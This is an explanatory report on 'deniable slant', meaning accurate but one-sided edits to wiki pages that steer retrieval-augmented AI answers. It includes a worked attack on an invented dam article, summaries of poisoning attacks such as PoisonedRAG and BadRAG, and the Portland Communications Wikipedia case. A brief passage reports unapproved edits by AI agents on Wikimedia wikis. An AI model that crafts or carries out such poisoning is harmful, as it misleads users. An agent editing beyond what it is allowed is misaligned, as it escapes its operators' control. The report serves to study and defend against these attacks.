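# True but slanted sources as a threat to AI systems that retrieve information

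## What is deniable slant, and why are AI systems that look things up exposed to it?

Many AI systems answer a question by fetching documents about it and writing an answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It gives a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, access to facts that are newer or more specialised than anything in its training, and it gives the user a page to check. But anyone who can change the documents may also be able to change the answer.

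Most research on that weakness concerns documents that contain falsehoods or hidden commands. A less conspicuous possibility is deniable slant, in which somebody makes a series of small changes to a reference page, such as an encyclopedia article. Each change leaves the page accurate and has a respectable reason, but together they move the page towards one side of a dispute. A RAG system that fetches the page may then repeat the slant in its answer and cite a source that most people trust.

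### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut every article into chunks of 100 words, which made 21 million passages. Before anyone asked a question, a neural network turned each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts about similar things get similar lists. A second network then turned each question into an embedding, and the retriever (the part of a RAG system that selects documents) picked the few passages that matched it best, five or ten of them during training. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, received only the question and those passages.

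The usual measure of a match is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. In the notation of Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, a question q and a passage d have the similarity score

SS(d) = E(q)·E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)

where E(q) and E(d) are the two embeddings. The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores. The score tracks what a passage is about, and nothing in it rewards a fair selection, so five passages in praise of a dam will beat a mixed set if they happen to lie closer to the question. More elaborate retrievers have the same gap. As Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, point out, they get better at finding relevant text, and a set of highly relevant documents can still cover only one side.

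Engineers have added a good deal to retrieval systems since 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that rewrite the question before searching, reorder the results with a second model, and prune or summarise the passages before the generator gets them. It also distinguishes pipelines, in which the designer fixes the steps in advance, from agents, in which the language model chooses as it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

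The store that Lewis and colleagues built was a snapshot, so an edit made to Wikipedia in January 2019 could not reach it until an engineer built a new index. Lewis and colleagues showed that building a new index is an easy way to update what the system knows. The delay keeps later bad edits out of the store, but a bad edit that is on the page on the day of the copy stays in the store even when other editors undo it the next morning.

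Live web search has no such snapshot. Google tells website owners that its AI search features use its ordinary ranking systems to fetch up-to-date pages from its index, and that the model sends out several related queries at once, called query fan-out. A question about a weedy lawn may set off separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free methods and prevention. With Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model Claude decides when to search, can search several times, and finishes with a cited answer. In Anthropic's worked example for developers, Claude looks up the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon and gets back a Wikipedia article. A slanted edit or its correction can therefore reach users of live search soon after it is posted.

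Live search is much harder to study, because outsiders cannot see why a given page came up. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) calls it opaque and cites BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that replaces it with a fixed collection of documents so that researchers can compare retrieval methods. Tang and colleagues note that the most widely used tests of RAG use Wikipedia as their collection. So a lot of what researchers know about these systems comes from fixed collections, while most of the public uses live search.

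### Slant, low salience and deniability

Slant is a shift in emphasis, order, wording or selection that favours one side without stating anything false. It is a property of the text and does not depend on the writer's intent. An honest editor who leaves resettlement surveys out of an article about a dam because they seem dull can slant it, just as the dam's press officer can by leaving them out on purpose.

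A low-salience edit is too small or too ordinary to draw reviewers' attention. It might change a verb, move a sentence, or trim a clause. Many low-salience edits have no slant, and some are simply false. Changing 1987 to 1978 is easy to miss, but anyone who looks up the date can refute it.

A deniable edit has a plausible innocent reason, such as brevity, sourcing or style, that its author can give if somebody notices the slant. An editor who cuts four paragraphs at once will attract attention but may still be able to defend the cut on grounds of length. A company that pastes its press release over an article produces obvious slant and has no plausible innocent reason to give.

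The threat comes from edits that combine these properties, and it usually takes more than one. A campaign is a series of edits by one actor or coordinated group that push in the same direction. Any evidence of purpose is probably in the campaign as a whole, since a single deniable edit looks the same whether a volunteer or a paid agent made it.

### Four edits to an article about a dam

In an invented example, the Kestow Dam supplies electricity to 300,000 homes, and its reservoir displaced 4,000 people. The dam has an article in an encyclopedia that anyone can edit. Its owner, Kestow Power, wants AI systems to answer more favorably when people ask whether the dam left the local population better off. Over some months, an employee of the company makes four edits to the article.

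| Edit | Before | After | Innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered opening | The article opens with the 4,000 displaced people and goes on to the 300,000 homes | The homes come first, and the displaced people come at the end of the opening | Readers want to know first what a dam is for |
| Softened verb | "Auditors found that compensation reached families late" | "Auditors said that compensation reached families late" | "Said" is the neutral word for reporting somebody's statement |
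| Removed evaluation | A paragraph summarises a university's critical evaluation: the incomes of resettled families fell, and so did fish catches downstream | The paragraph is gone | "Too detailed" for a general article |
| Charity paragraph | The article has nothing on the owner's giving | A new paragraph, with newspaper sources, covers a clinic and scholarships that Kestow Power pays for in the valley | The facts are accurate, sourced and of local interest |

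Nothing in the edited article is false. A reviewer could object to the removal only on grounds of editorial judgement, on which reasonable people often differ.

Each edit affects a RAG system differently. If the system stores articles in 100-word chunks, a sentence moved past the hundredth word ends up in a different passage from the opening, and the retriever may not select that passage. Replacing "found" with "said" should barely change the embedding, so the retriever would return the same passage, but with weaker wording for the generator to work from. Once the evaluation is deleted, no retriever can return it from that page. An agent might still find the study on the university's own site, but the paragraph that would have alerted it to the study is gone. The charity paragraph, which mentions a clinic and scholarships, is close in subject to a question about local people's welfare, so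 it could take one of the k retrieval slots from a less flattering passage.

That much follows from how the parts fit together, but only experiments can show how large the effect on a real answer would be. There are reasons to expect it to be smaller than the mechanics suggest. The generator can also use what it learned in training. In one test by Lewis and colleagues, the system still answered 11.8 per cent of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A model that learned about the evaluation of the dam in training may therefore mention it even if the retrieved pages don't. Query fan-out also retrieves other pages that the staff of Kestow Power have not edited.

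The qualities engineers look for in a RAG system tend to pass slant along. Yang and colleagues observe that the more faithfully a model follows its retrieved material, the more likely its answer is to carry over that material's stance. RAGAS, a standard set of measures, scores answers on whether they agree with the retrieved text and address the question. An answer that accurately restates a one-sided page can score well on both.

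The AI system's user is also worse placed to detect slant than someone reading the encyclopedia directly. A suspicious reader of a wiki can open the edit history and find the deleted paragraph in a minute or two. According to Anthropic's documentation, its search tool returns a page's address, title, text and date of last update, but no record of who changed what. The citation shown to the user contains at most 150 characters of the source, which is enough to confirm that the page contains a given sentence, as it does in the dam case.

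### What the attacker can and cannot touch

The attacker wants to change the balance of the answers to a contested question. A small shift across many answers would count as success, and no particular sentence has to appear in them.

The attacker can edit only user-generated content, meaning pages that members of the public can write or edit, such as wikis and forums. The attacker cannot change the retriever, the generator, the user's question or the other pages that a search returns. Every edit must also survive review, since other editors can revert it, demand a source or look at the account's history. The attacker therefore has to keep each edit small and avoid any claim that a fact-checker could refute.

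The closest published threat models differ in what the attacker can do. Wu and Saxena, whose attack also uses only accurate passages, let the adversary add a limited number of new passages to the store but not change existing entries. The new passages must therefore score higher for relevance than the honest ones to be retrieved. They must also take one side and contain no telltale signs such as false claims or odd phrasing. Yang and colleagues define stance poisoning similarly, as the injection of factually correct but highly one-sided documents.

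The editor of the dam article is in nearly the opposite position to someone planting a new document. The page already ranks well, so the editor does not have to get it into the search results. But the editor shares the page with people who may object and can slant it only a little at a time, whereas someone writing a new document can make all of it partisan. Findings about whole planted documents do not necessarily apply to small edits on an existing page, and there is no obvious rule for using them to estimate the effect of such edits.

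Deniable slant is a form of knowledge poisoning, which means placing or altering documents so that a RAG system gives the answers an attacker wants. The better-known forms leave evidence that a defender can find. The best-studied attack, PoisonedRAG, plants falsehoods. Yang and colleagues report that with five malicious texts for each target question, in a store of millions of documents, it produced the attacker's chosen answer 90 to 97 per cent of the time. A system that checks claims against other sources has at least a chance of catching these falsehoods. Other attacks plant hidden instructions for the model, for example to misuse a tool or leak private material from the conversation. Wu and Saxena describe defences that search for such text by its distinctive linguistic features. Vandalism, the oldest problem of open wikis, is cruder. A page full of obscenities has no innocent explanation,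 and the first reader can see that something is wrong.

A fact-check would not flag the dam article, because everything in it is true. Yang and colleagues write that defences that sort true from false do not apply to their own one-sided documents either, since the attack works through the selection of evidence. The closest earlier attack they name is a mode of BadRAG that steers the tone of answers by presenting facts selectively. However, BadRAG relies on specially built passages that are retrieved when a question contains a trigger, while the edits to the dam article need no trigger.

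### How true statements mislead

The harm that a removal can do is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the dam article originally reports ten independent findings on whether local people ended up better off. Five favour the dam and five count against it. Each has a likelihood ratio of 2, which means that a favourable finding is twice as probable if the dam helped as if it did not, and an unfavourable one twice as probable if it did not help. A reader with no prior opinion starts at even odds and multiplies:

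1 × 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1

The odds stay even, as they should. Now the editor removes the evaluation, and with it two unfavourable findings, the one on incomes and the one on fish. A reader who does not know about the removal multiplies what is left:

1 × 2⁵ × (1/2)³ = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80 per cent. This reader has reasoned correctly from true premises, and checking the eight remaining findings would not reveal a problem. Someone who knew that two unfavourable findings were missing would add them back and return to 50 per cent.

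The odds are also 4 to 1 if an article omits two unfavourable findings from a hundred evenly divided ones instead of from ten, because fifty favourable findings against forty-eight unfavourable ones leaves the same surplus of two. In this idealised setting, a longer article offers no protection, though a human reader would be unlikely to multiply the odds across all ninety-eight findings.

The softened verb fits into the same calculation. If "said" instead of "found" leads the reader to give the audit a ratio of 1.5 when it deserved 2, the odds rise by another third, to about 5.3 to 1, or 84 per cent. The reordered opening would not affect an ideal reasoner, because multiplying the ratios in a different order gives the same result. The same reasoner would give the charity paragraph a ratio near 1, since a clinic that the company chose to fund is not an effect of the dam. Reordering and padding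 work only on readers or models that can take in only a limited amount of text or that pay uneven attention to it.

The calculation shows that reasoning well about the visible evidence does not protect a system when that evidence is a biased sample. The 80 per cent figure does not predict how far a given system will move. Real findings are seldom independent. Two surveys of the same resettled families, for example, partly repeat each other, so losing one shifts the odds by less than a factor of two. A language model also does not multiply likelihood ratios when it writes an answer.

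### When silence gives the game away

Economists have studied the same problem in salesmen. Their best-known result comes from *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), which models a seller who has several pieces of data about a product. The seller can report or conceal each piece but cannot misreport any, perhaps because the buyer can verify claims or because the law punishes false advertising. The buyer knows that the seller wants to sell as much as possible. Milgrom proved that, surprisingly, the seller discloses everything relevant to the purchase in equilibrium.

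A seller can always reveal all the data, so anything else the seller chooses to do must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. But a rational buyer who understands the seller's strategy cannot overestimate quality on average. The estimate must therefore always equal what the full data would justify. In practice, the buyer reaches it by assuming the worst about anything missing, so withholding bad news hurts the seller more than disclosing it would.

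If readers of encyclopedias and the models that serve them behaved like Milgrom's buyer, removing the evaluation of the dam would gain Kestow Power nothing, because they would assume the missing evaluation was unfavorable. But this result requires a buyer who can tell that something is missing. As Milgrom makes explicit, the buyer in the model can in effect verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." Nothing in the edited dam article shows that something is missing.

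Milgrom also worked out a version in which the buyer can take in only k of the N observations. In one equilibrium, the seller reports the k most favourable ones, and the buyer, expecting this, assumes that the others are no better than the weakest one reported. Encyclopedia articles have a similar limit. No article can include every study, so "too detailed" is a believable reason for cutting one. But unlike the buyer, who knows that the seller wants to make a sale, an encyclopedia reader expects the selection to come from people with no stake in it, and so does not make the same assumption about what was left out.

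Treating every omission as suspicious would be a mistake. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, explains that buyers are not justified in assuming the worst about a silent seller when sellers sometimes have no information and cannot prove it. A buyer who punishes all silence will then punish honest sellers. Similarly, most articles about dams lack a critical evaluation because nobody has carried one out or nobody has added it to the article, and a deniable omission is hard to distinguish from these innocent ones.

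People also fail to reason as the theory predicts in settings far simpler than an encyclopedia. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a sender-and-receiver game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their mistakes. Users of an AI system rarely get feedback of that kind, such as being told later that the page behind an answer was missing a paragraph.

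Philosophers of science have modelled what happens when the audience takes the evidence at face value. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) starts from the tobacco industry of the 1950s, whose research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that played up favourable studies. In the paper's simulation, scientists test whether a new treatment, B, beats an old one, A, which works half the time. B is in fact better, with a success rate of, say, 55 per cent. The scientists share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers run no tests. They listen to some of the scientists and start out doubtful, with an average credence of 25 per cent that B is better. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results, which are genuine, and passes on to the policy makers only those that happen to favour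 A.

Under many of the model's settings, the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite, even though no one had faked a result or run a bad study. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that misleading the public doesn't require outright fraud, which is riskier and often less effective than selecting among real results. This may best explain why a careful attacker would prefer slant to lies.

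Policy makers were harder to fool when they listened to more scientists. They were also harder to fool when the difference between the treatments was large or the literature consisted of large studies, because few results then pointed the wrong way and the propagandist had little to pass on. In a variant where the propagandist runs the experiments and publishes selectively, a propagandist with resources for 1,000 trials misleads most by running 1,000 studies of one trial each. If B's true success rate is 55 per cent, that yields about 450 failures to publish and roughly 550 successes to withhold. A single study of 1,000 trials would very probably have supported B, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish.

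Unlike the editor of the dam article, who removes true results, the propagandist in the model adds true results to what policy makers already hear, so some count twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the pattern held but the propagandist became weaker, particularly against policy makers who listened to many scientists. For a RAG system, the nearest equivalent to the number of scientists would be the number of independent sources it reads before answering. If the analogy holds, an answer built on one encyclopedia article is the easiest to slant.

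The harm also didn't require malice. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by passing on one result for each side in every round. The policy makers, who now got all their information from the journalist, took longer to accept the better treatment.

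## What slanted editing has been found on Wikipedia and other wikis?

The even-handed journalist in that simulation would have broken Wikipedia's rule of due weight. Under this rule, the encyclopedia's volunteer editors aim to cover each view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, rather than give each side of a dispute the same space. An article about the Earth can leave out modern flat-Earthers. An editor who presented them as geologists' equals would mislead readers, even if the article accurately stated what both groups believe.

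### The rules, and what it costs to check them

Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which covers nearly every form of slant, includes a rule on due weight. Under that policy, editors can give a view too much weight through how much detail or text they give it, how prominently they place it, which statements they put side by side or which images they choose. The employee of Kestow Power therefore breaks the rule by moving the mention of the displaced people to the end of the opening and by adding a flattering paragraph about a clinic.

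The employee can also cite the policy to defend the edits. Under the policy, editors should give minor aspects of a subject only as much space as the sources do, so the employee can argue for cutting a paragraph as "too detailed". Editors should also use "said" rather than "claimed", because "claimed" hints at doubt. But they shouldn't present an uncontested fact as somebody's opinion, so whether to write "the auditors said" depends on whether anyone serious disputes the audit, and editors could argue about that for weeks.

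Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors must be able to attribute everything in an article to a reliable published source. A reviewer can check this easily by opening the cited source and looking for the statement. But the policy covers only what is in the article. All four edits to the dam article satisfy it, including the deletion, which leaves no statement to verify.

Due weight takes far more work to check, because the reviewer has to know what the whole body of sources contains. Under Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, volunteers who handle requests from paid editors should do about that much work. They should search for independent sources themselves, make sure that nothing important is missing, and look for unnecessary detail that may be there to overwhelm something negative. The charity paragraph fits that last description quite well, but a volunteer would only check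 for such detail after learning that the paragraph came from the company.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, requires anyone who edits for pay to disclose their employer, client and any other relevant affiliation. A Wikipedia guideline also strongly discourages paid editors from changing articles directly, without quite forbidding it, and invites them to propose changes on the article's discussion page instead. An undisclosed paid edit breaks the disclosure rule even if it improves the article. The rule doesn't cover unpaid enthusiasts, who can also slant articles. Volunteers who investigate a suspicious account must follow Wikipedia's harassment policy, which bars them from revealing an editor's identity against that editor's wishes.

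### The Portland Communications case

In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, accused the London public relations firm Portland Communications of commissioning secret edits to Wikipedia for its clients. The reporter, Claire Wilmot, relied on Portland insiders and an analysis of the edits.

The Jerusalem Post (2026) recounts that in 2012 the British politician Tom Watson discovered that Portland had tried to remove a client's beer, Stella Artois, from a Wikipedia article about the term "wife-beater", a nickname for the drink. Portland then began to outsource such work, according to the Bureau. Seven Portland insiders told the Bureau that partners at the firm used one web consultant for about a decade. The Bureau linked the consultant's company, Web3 Consulting, to a network of 26 sockpuppets, accounts that one person operates while posing as several.

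According to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*, the alleged edits for Portland ran from 2016 to 2024, and Web3 made many of the edits up to 2021. Wikipedia eventually banned the network on suspicion of paid editing.

The three main clients or causes in the edits were Qatar, Libya and AGRA. Several networks of accounts, including the one linked to Web3, edited pages about Qatar, which was preparing to host the 2022 football World Cup amid criticism of how it treated migrant workers. In Libya, Portland's job in 2016 was to promote the Tripoli-based side in a dispute over the country's sovereign wealth fund. AGRA, formerly the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, is a farming programme that the Gates Foundation supports. U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* describes the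 AGRA edits in the most detail.

The edits were of different kinds, and only some of them were deniable slant.

| Subject | Reported edit | Kind | Fit with deniable slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Buried references to critical reporting under favourable material | Slant | Good, provided the new material was accurate |
| Libya | Promoted one side of the post-Gaddafi government over the other | Probably slant | Unclear without the wording of the edits |
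| Two Qatari businessmen | Erased all mention of a London lawsuit that accused them of financing terrorism | Removal | Partial, since a complete deletion is easy to see |
| AGRA | Removed a reference to a critical study from Tufts University | Removal | Good |
| AGRA | Removed a whole section of evaluations and critiques | Removal | Partial, since the edit was large |
| AGRA | Replaced critical material with promotional language or AGRA's own publications | Slant, with weaker sources | Partial, since promotional wording attracts reviewers |
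| AGRA | Moved the deadline for a target from 2020 to 2021 | Factual change | Poor, since anyone can look up the original deadline |

The removal of the Tufts study is the closest real counterpart to the missing evaluation of the Kestow Dam. The study's author, Timothy Wise, used national agricultural data to argue that AGRA failed to meet its goals, which included doubling the incomes of 30 million small farmers. By his figures, the number of hungry people in the countries concerned rose by about 30 per cent. The edit that removed the study put no false statement in its place. Wilmot told Wise that the removals from the AGRA page were among the most egregious in the network's record.

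Some parts of the story are better supported than others. Anyone can inspect the edits, because Wikipedia keeps every version of a page. The evidence connecting the accounts to Portland comes from the insiders and the Bureau's analysis. The evidence connecting a client to a particular edit is weaker still. AGRA confirmed that it had hired Portland, but denied knowing about Web3 and pointed to its own policies against breaking other websites' rules. The Gates Foundation told Wise that it "was not involved in any effort to edit Wikipedia pages related to AGRA". Wise, who has also written for U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that campaigns on food and farming, is hardly neutral.

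Portland's founder, Tim Allan, was the British prime minister's communications chief when the report appeared and resigned in February, according to Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry*. Briefly's summary says there is no suggestion that Allan ordered the changes or knew of them. The Jerusalem Post asked Portland for comment but printed no reply. The Chartered Institute of Public Relations, the British professional body, called it unethical to edit Wikipedia for a client. It tells members never to do so except to remove vandalism, which is stricter than Wikipedia's own guideline.

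Wilmot warned that edits like these can have far-reaching effects because search engines and AI systems use Wikipedia so much. That is plausible, but none of the reporting tested how AI systems answered questions about AGRA while the study was missing, so the size of any effect on their answers is unknown. The case is good evidence that agents make such edits for their clients and that the edits can last.

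### How long the edits last

Wikipedia usually removes crude damage quickly. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) cites early research in which volunteers repaired most vandalism within minutes, and automated tools such as ClueBot NG now help. Hoaxes, which are articles about things that do not exist, are a little more likely to survive. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) found that editors caught most hoaxes quickly, but a small number lasted a long time and were widely cited on other websites.

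Nobody seems to have produced similar figures for slanted edits or for undisclosed paid ones, but the AGRA article provides one case for comparison. The sockpuppets made their edits in 2020 and 2021, and Wikipedia's editors restored the missing research only after the Bureau's report in January 2026, so it was absent for at least four years. The ban on the network did not restore it, because banning an account does not undo its earlier edits, and evidently no one went back through all of them.

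In July 2021 an editor whom Wilmot did not connect to the network deleted a long section of critiques from the same article, and other editors restored it the same day. According to U.S. Right to Know, editors had grown suspicious of promotional changes to the page by that summer. Their suspicion may explain the restoration better than the size of the deletion does, since the network had also removed an entire section.

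Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at Citizen Lab, which studies digital threats to civil society, thinks small edits are the effective ones. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), Fittarelli explains that they make a narrative credible "precisely because they are hardly noticeable". One example is an edit from the network of a Dutch royal palace. The article on a princess described information she had given as "incomplete and false", and the editor removed "and false", leaving a word that was still accurate. Fittarelli's view is an expert judgement with no measurement behind it.

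It would be hard to measure how long slanted edits stay in place. For vandalism, the page history usually shows both the bad edit and its reversal, so researchers can calculate the time between them. For slant, they can time only the edits that somebody eventually recognised. Slanted edits still in place have no end date, and nobody knows which they are, so an average taken from the recognised cases will tend to be too short. The duration matters for AI systems that retrieve from Wikipedia. For example, a RAG system built on a 2023 copy could not have retrieved the Tufts study from the AGRA page.

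### When the administrators are the problem

Unlike Portland's subcontractors, who had to get their edits past Wikipedia's volunteers, the people who slanted the Croatian-language Wikipedia had taken over its volunteer-run institutions. In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) used 15 interviews to study how this happened, mostly with editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions and people who work across many editions. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and reverted or blocked editors who objected.

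The article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime ran during the Second World War, was both inaccurate and slanted. Between 2017 and 2020 it inaccurately called Jasenovac a "collection and labour camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. The article also gave historians' figures for the number of victims the same weight as the much lower estimates of known Holocaust deniers. A reader could verify that each party had given its figure, but presenting them as equally credible was deceptive, as it was in the case of the well-meaning journalist.

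One former editor told Kharazian and colleagues that administrators watched for additions on LGBT and other progressive subjects and repeatedly deleted them over technicalities of language or style. This is one person's recollection. If it is accurate, the administrators could deny that the deletions were biased, and they also had the power to settle any complaint about them.

Unlike the AGRA edits, the capture was publicly known. Editors complained about it on Wikipedia's public pages, and in 2018 the news site *Balkan Insight* ran an article headlined "How Croatian Wikipedia Made a Concentration Camp Disappear", in which Croatian historians called the encyclopedia unreliable. The administrators still kept control for about two more years, which suggests that exposure alone does little when the people exposed are the ones who would have to act on it.

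Serbian Wikipedia has the same software, a closely related language and a similar number of readers, yet it largely escaped capture. Kharazian and colleagues give three reasons why the Croatian edition was captured and others were not. First, the Croatian and Serbian editions were more attractive targets than the smaller Bosnian edition and the combined Serbo-Croatian one, because they had large audiences and a national identity to appeal to. Second, the editions chose their leaders differently. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled giving administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month. In the Croatian edition, advancement depended on knowing the right people, and for a time one person was practically the only active "bureaucrat", the rank that appoints and removes administrators. The leading group also placed allies among the checkusers, who can see the technical data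 that exposes sockpuppets. An official who had handled such cases said that one of these allies later fabricated data.

The third reason is that the Croatian edition had few written rules. It had no procedure for removing an administrator who abused the position and no finished policy on when to block an editor. Serbian Wikipedia had both, as well as a local non-profit chapter that brought outside attention. The study relies on 15 interviews and essentially two cases, so other explanations could also fit. For example, Serbian Wikipedia has a larger pool of speakers to recruit editors from. Kharazian and colleagues mention reports of similar trouble in the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions, so the Croatian case was probably not an isolated one.

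Capture of a wiki is a different danger from the one this report covers. It takes years of organisation and control over the people who settle editing disputes, and it allows outright falsehoods. The attacker described earlier neither has nor needs that control.

### What happens when opponents share a page

There is good evidence that open editing can also reduce slant. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, analysed millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's leanings from how much that editor contributed to conservative and to liberal articles. Teams with a balance of both sides produced higher-quality articles than like-minded teams, and the effect was clearest in politics. Kharazian and colleagues relate the proposed explanation that balanced teams argue longer on the discussion pages,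 so the resulting article has to cover more than one point of view. One Serbian Wikipedia editor likewise remembered a split between liberals and right-wingers that was "really like 50-50", and another thought the mixture had kept any one clan from taking over.

Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared the slant of Wikipedia articles on US politics with that of *Encyclopædia Britannica* articles on the same subjects. The Wikipedia articles were more biased overall, but the gap narrowed as an article went through more revisions.

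A campaign to slant a famous and bitterly contested article would meet opponents who know the subject and scrutinise the wording. Most pages in the Portland case were less contested, since a development programme or a pair of businessmen will seldom attract a balanced mix of partisans. One interviewee, who had led an effort to remove climate change denial from many language editions, told Kharazian and colleagues that Wikipedia's mechanisms against disinformation are really good but need many editors, which smaller editions and less visible English articles often lack. The findings on mixed teams are also correlations. Subjects that attract editors from both sides may also attract careful editors, and adding a few partisans to a quiet article would not necessarily improve it.

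Automated editing could stretch those volunteers further. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found unapproved edits by AI agents that it believed OpenAI operated (Greig, 2026). But *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the Foundation as saying that almost all the edits were tests and that general readers would not have seen them.

### Do changes to Wikipedia matter outside it?

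People have a reason to slant Wikipedia because readers act on what it contains. Two randomised experiments show this, including among readers who ought to have better sources.

Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues (2022), in *Trial by Internet*, tested whether Wikipedia articles influence judges. Law students wrote new articles about more than 150 Irish Supreme Court decisions. The researchers published a randomly chosen half and held back the rest, so any later difference between the groups had to come from the articles or from chance. Decisions with a published article gained over 20 per cent more citations in later judgments. The increase came mainly from the High Court and was mostly absent in the appeal courts. The wording of judgments also showed traces of the articles, which suggests that some judges or their clerks had read them and not merely noticed that a case existed.

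The result is more relevant to removal than to subtler slant, because the researchers compared having a whole article with having none. If an article raises a decision's citations by 20 per cent, a decision without one gets about a sixth fewer citations than it would have with one, and no judge would know why. The students wrote honest articles, and the researchers did not test smaller changes such as reordering an opening or weakening a verb.

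*Wikipedia Matters* (2019), by Marit Hinnosaar and colleagues, reports an experiment closer in scale to an ordinary edit. They added text and photographs to randomly chosen pages about Spanish cities in the Dutch, French, German and Italian editions, then compared how many nights tourists from the matching countries spent in each city. The additions raised overnight stays by about 9 per cent in the tourist season, and most of the effect came from pages that had been short and incomplete. If this carries over to the dam, the charity paragraph would help Kestow Power more in a short, incomplete article than in a long one, whereas the article's length made no difference to the ideal reasoner.

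Both experiments show that modest, accurate changes to Wikipedia can alter decisions made elsewhere. The changes had an effect even though the human readers had other sources within reach, as a RAG system often does. Neither experiment involved an AI system or an attempt to favour one side of a dispute.

### Why caught campaigns cannot show how common this is

Wilmot believes that the network in the Portland investigation is a small part of a broader effort, and The Elephant's *AGRA Exposed for Censoring Criticism of Its Green Revolution* (2026) calls it the tip of a large iceberg. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales had the opposite impression in 2007, when he was asked about public relations agencies that edit articles. He said that they do it, "but perhaps less than you would expect".

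The share of all edits or sources that are manipulated, called the base rate, is unknown because nobody knows what fraction of campaigns are discovered. Ten discoveries could mean 20 campaigns exist, if editors and journalists find half of them, or 1,000, if they find one in a hundred. The true number cannot be worked out from the ten alone, because calculating the fraction discovered also requires a count of the campaigns that nobody has found.

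The campaigns that have been caught are also an unrepresentative sample. The largest known ones did things that a careful campaign would avoid. In 2015 Wikipedia's editors uncovered 381 accounts used to extort money from businesses in return for promotional articles. In 2025 they exposed around 200 accounts that had been used for more than a decade to promote one composer, in 335 languages. Portland's alleged operation was more discreet, and much of what is known about it comes from insiders who chose to talk. A campaign with fewer people and no disgruntled employees might have left only a few ordinary-looking edits.

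Capture-recapture, a statistical method that ecologists use to count fish, can help estimate how many covert editing campaigns have gone undetected. Suppose that two teams search independently. One finds 40 campaigns, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 30 per cent of the first team's campaigns, so if it finds 30 per cent of all campaigns, its 30 finds imply a total of 100. The calculation assumes that every campaign is equally easy to find. But if a campaign is careless enough for one team to catch, the other is likely to catch it too, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The estimate also leaves out campaigns that neither team could recognise.

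A better approach is to start with all the edits from a source, including the innocent ones. Virgil Griffith did something like this in 2007 with WikiScanner, a database that matched edits by people who had not logged in to the organisations whose networks they had used, including companies, churches, government departments and newspapers. Most of the edits were minor or harmless, though reporters found many embarrassing exceptions. This is some evidence against assuming the worst about every edit from an interested party. But WikiScanner could not trace edits made from registered accounts, which all 26 of the sockpuppets used, and a match showed only that someone had used the organisation's network, not that the organisation had asked for the edit.

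Reviewers could instead judge a random sample of all edits for slant, without knowing who made each one. This would avoid the bias towards clumsy campaigns and give a usable figure for how much slant enters Wikipedia, but it would not show how much of that slant is deliberate.

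## What does search optimisation show about steering AI answers through their sources?

Much of the trade in steering AI answers is open, unlike covert campaigns on Wikipedia, which are hard to count. It grew out of search engine optimisation, or SEO, which means getting web pages to rank higher in search results. The SEO industry is worth more than $80 billion a year, according to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026). Once chatbots began to answer questions from web pages, marketers started selling generative engine optimisation, or GEO, which means shaping web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or favour it. GEO researchers also change a page and measure what happens to the answer, a test that the reporting on Portland lacked.

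### Open, covert and false

Honest optimisers and manipulators both want visibility and change the text that a model reads. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, suggests four questions to tell them apart. Do the facts and qualifications remain true? Can a reader verify the statistics, reviews and references? Is the page free of hidden commands to the model? Does it disclose its commercial purpose and treat competitors fairly?

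A company that gives its own product page clearer headings and accurate figures passes all four. This is open persuasion because anyone can see that the company is the source. A company that pays people to pose as ordinary customers and praise it on a forum is acting covertly, even if the praise is true. An invented statistic or review is false even if the company publishes it under its own name.

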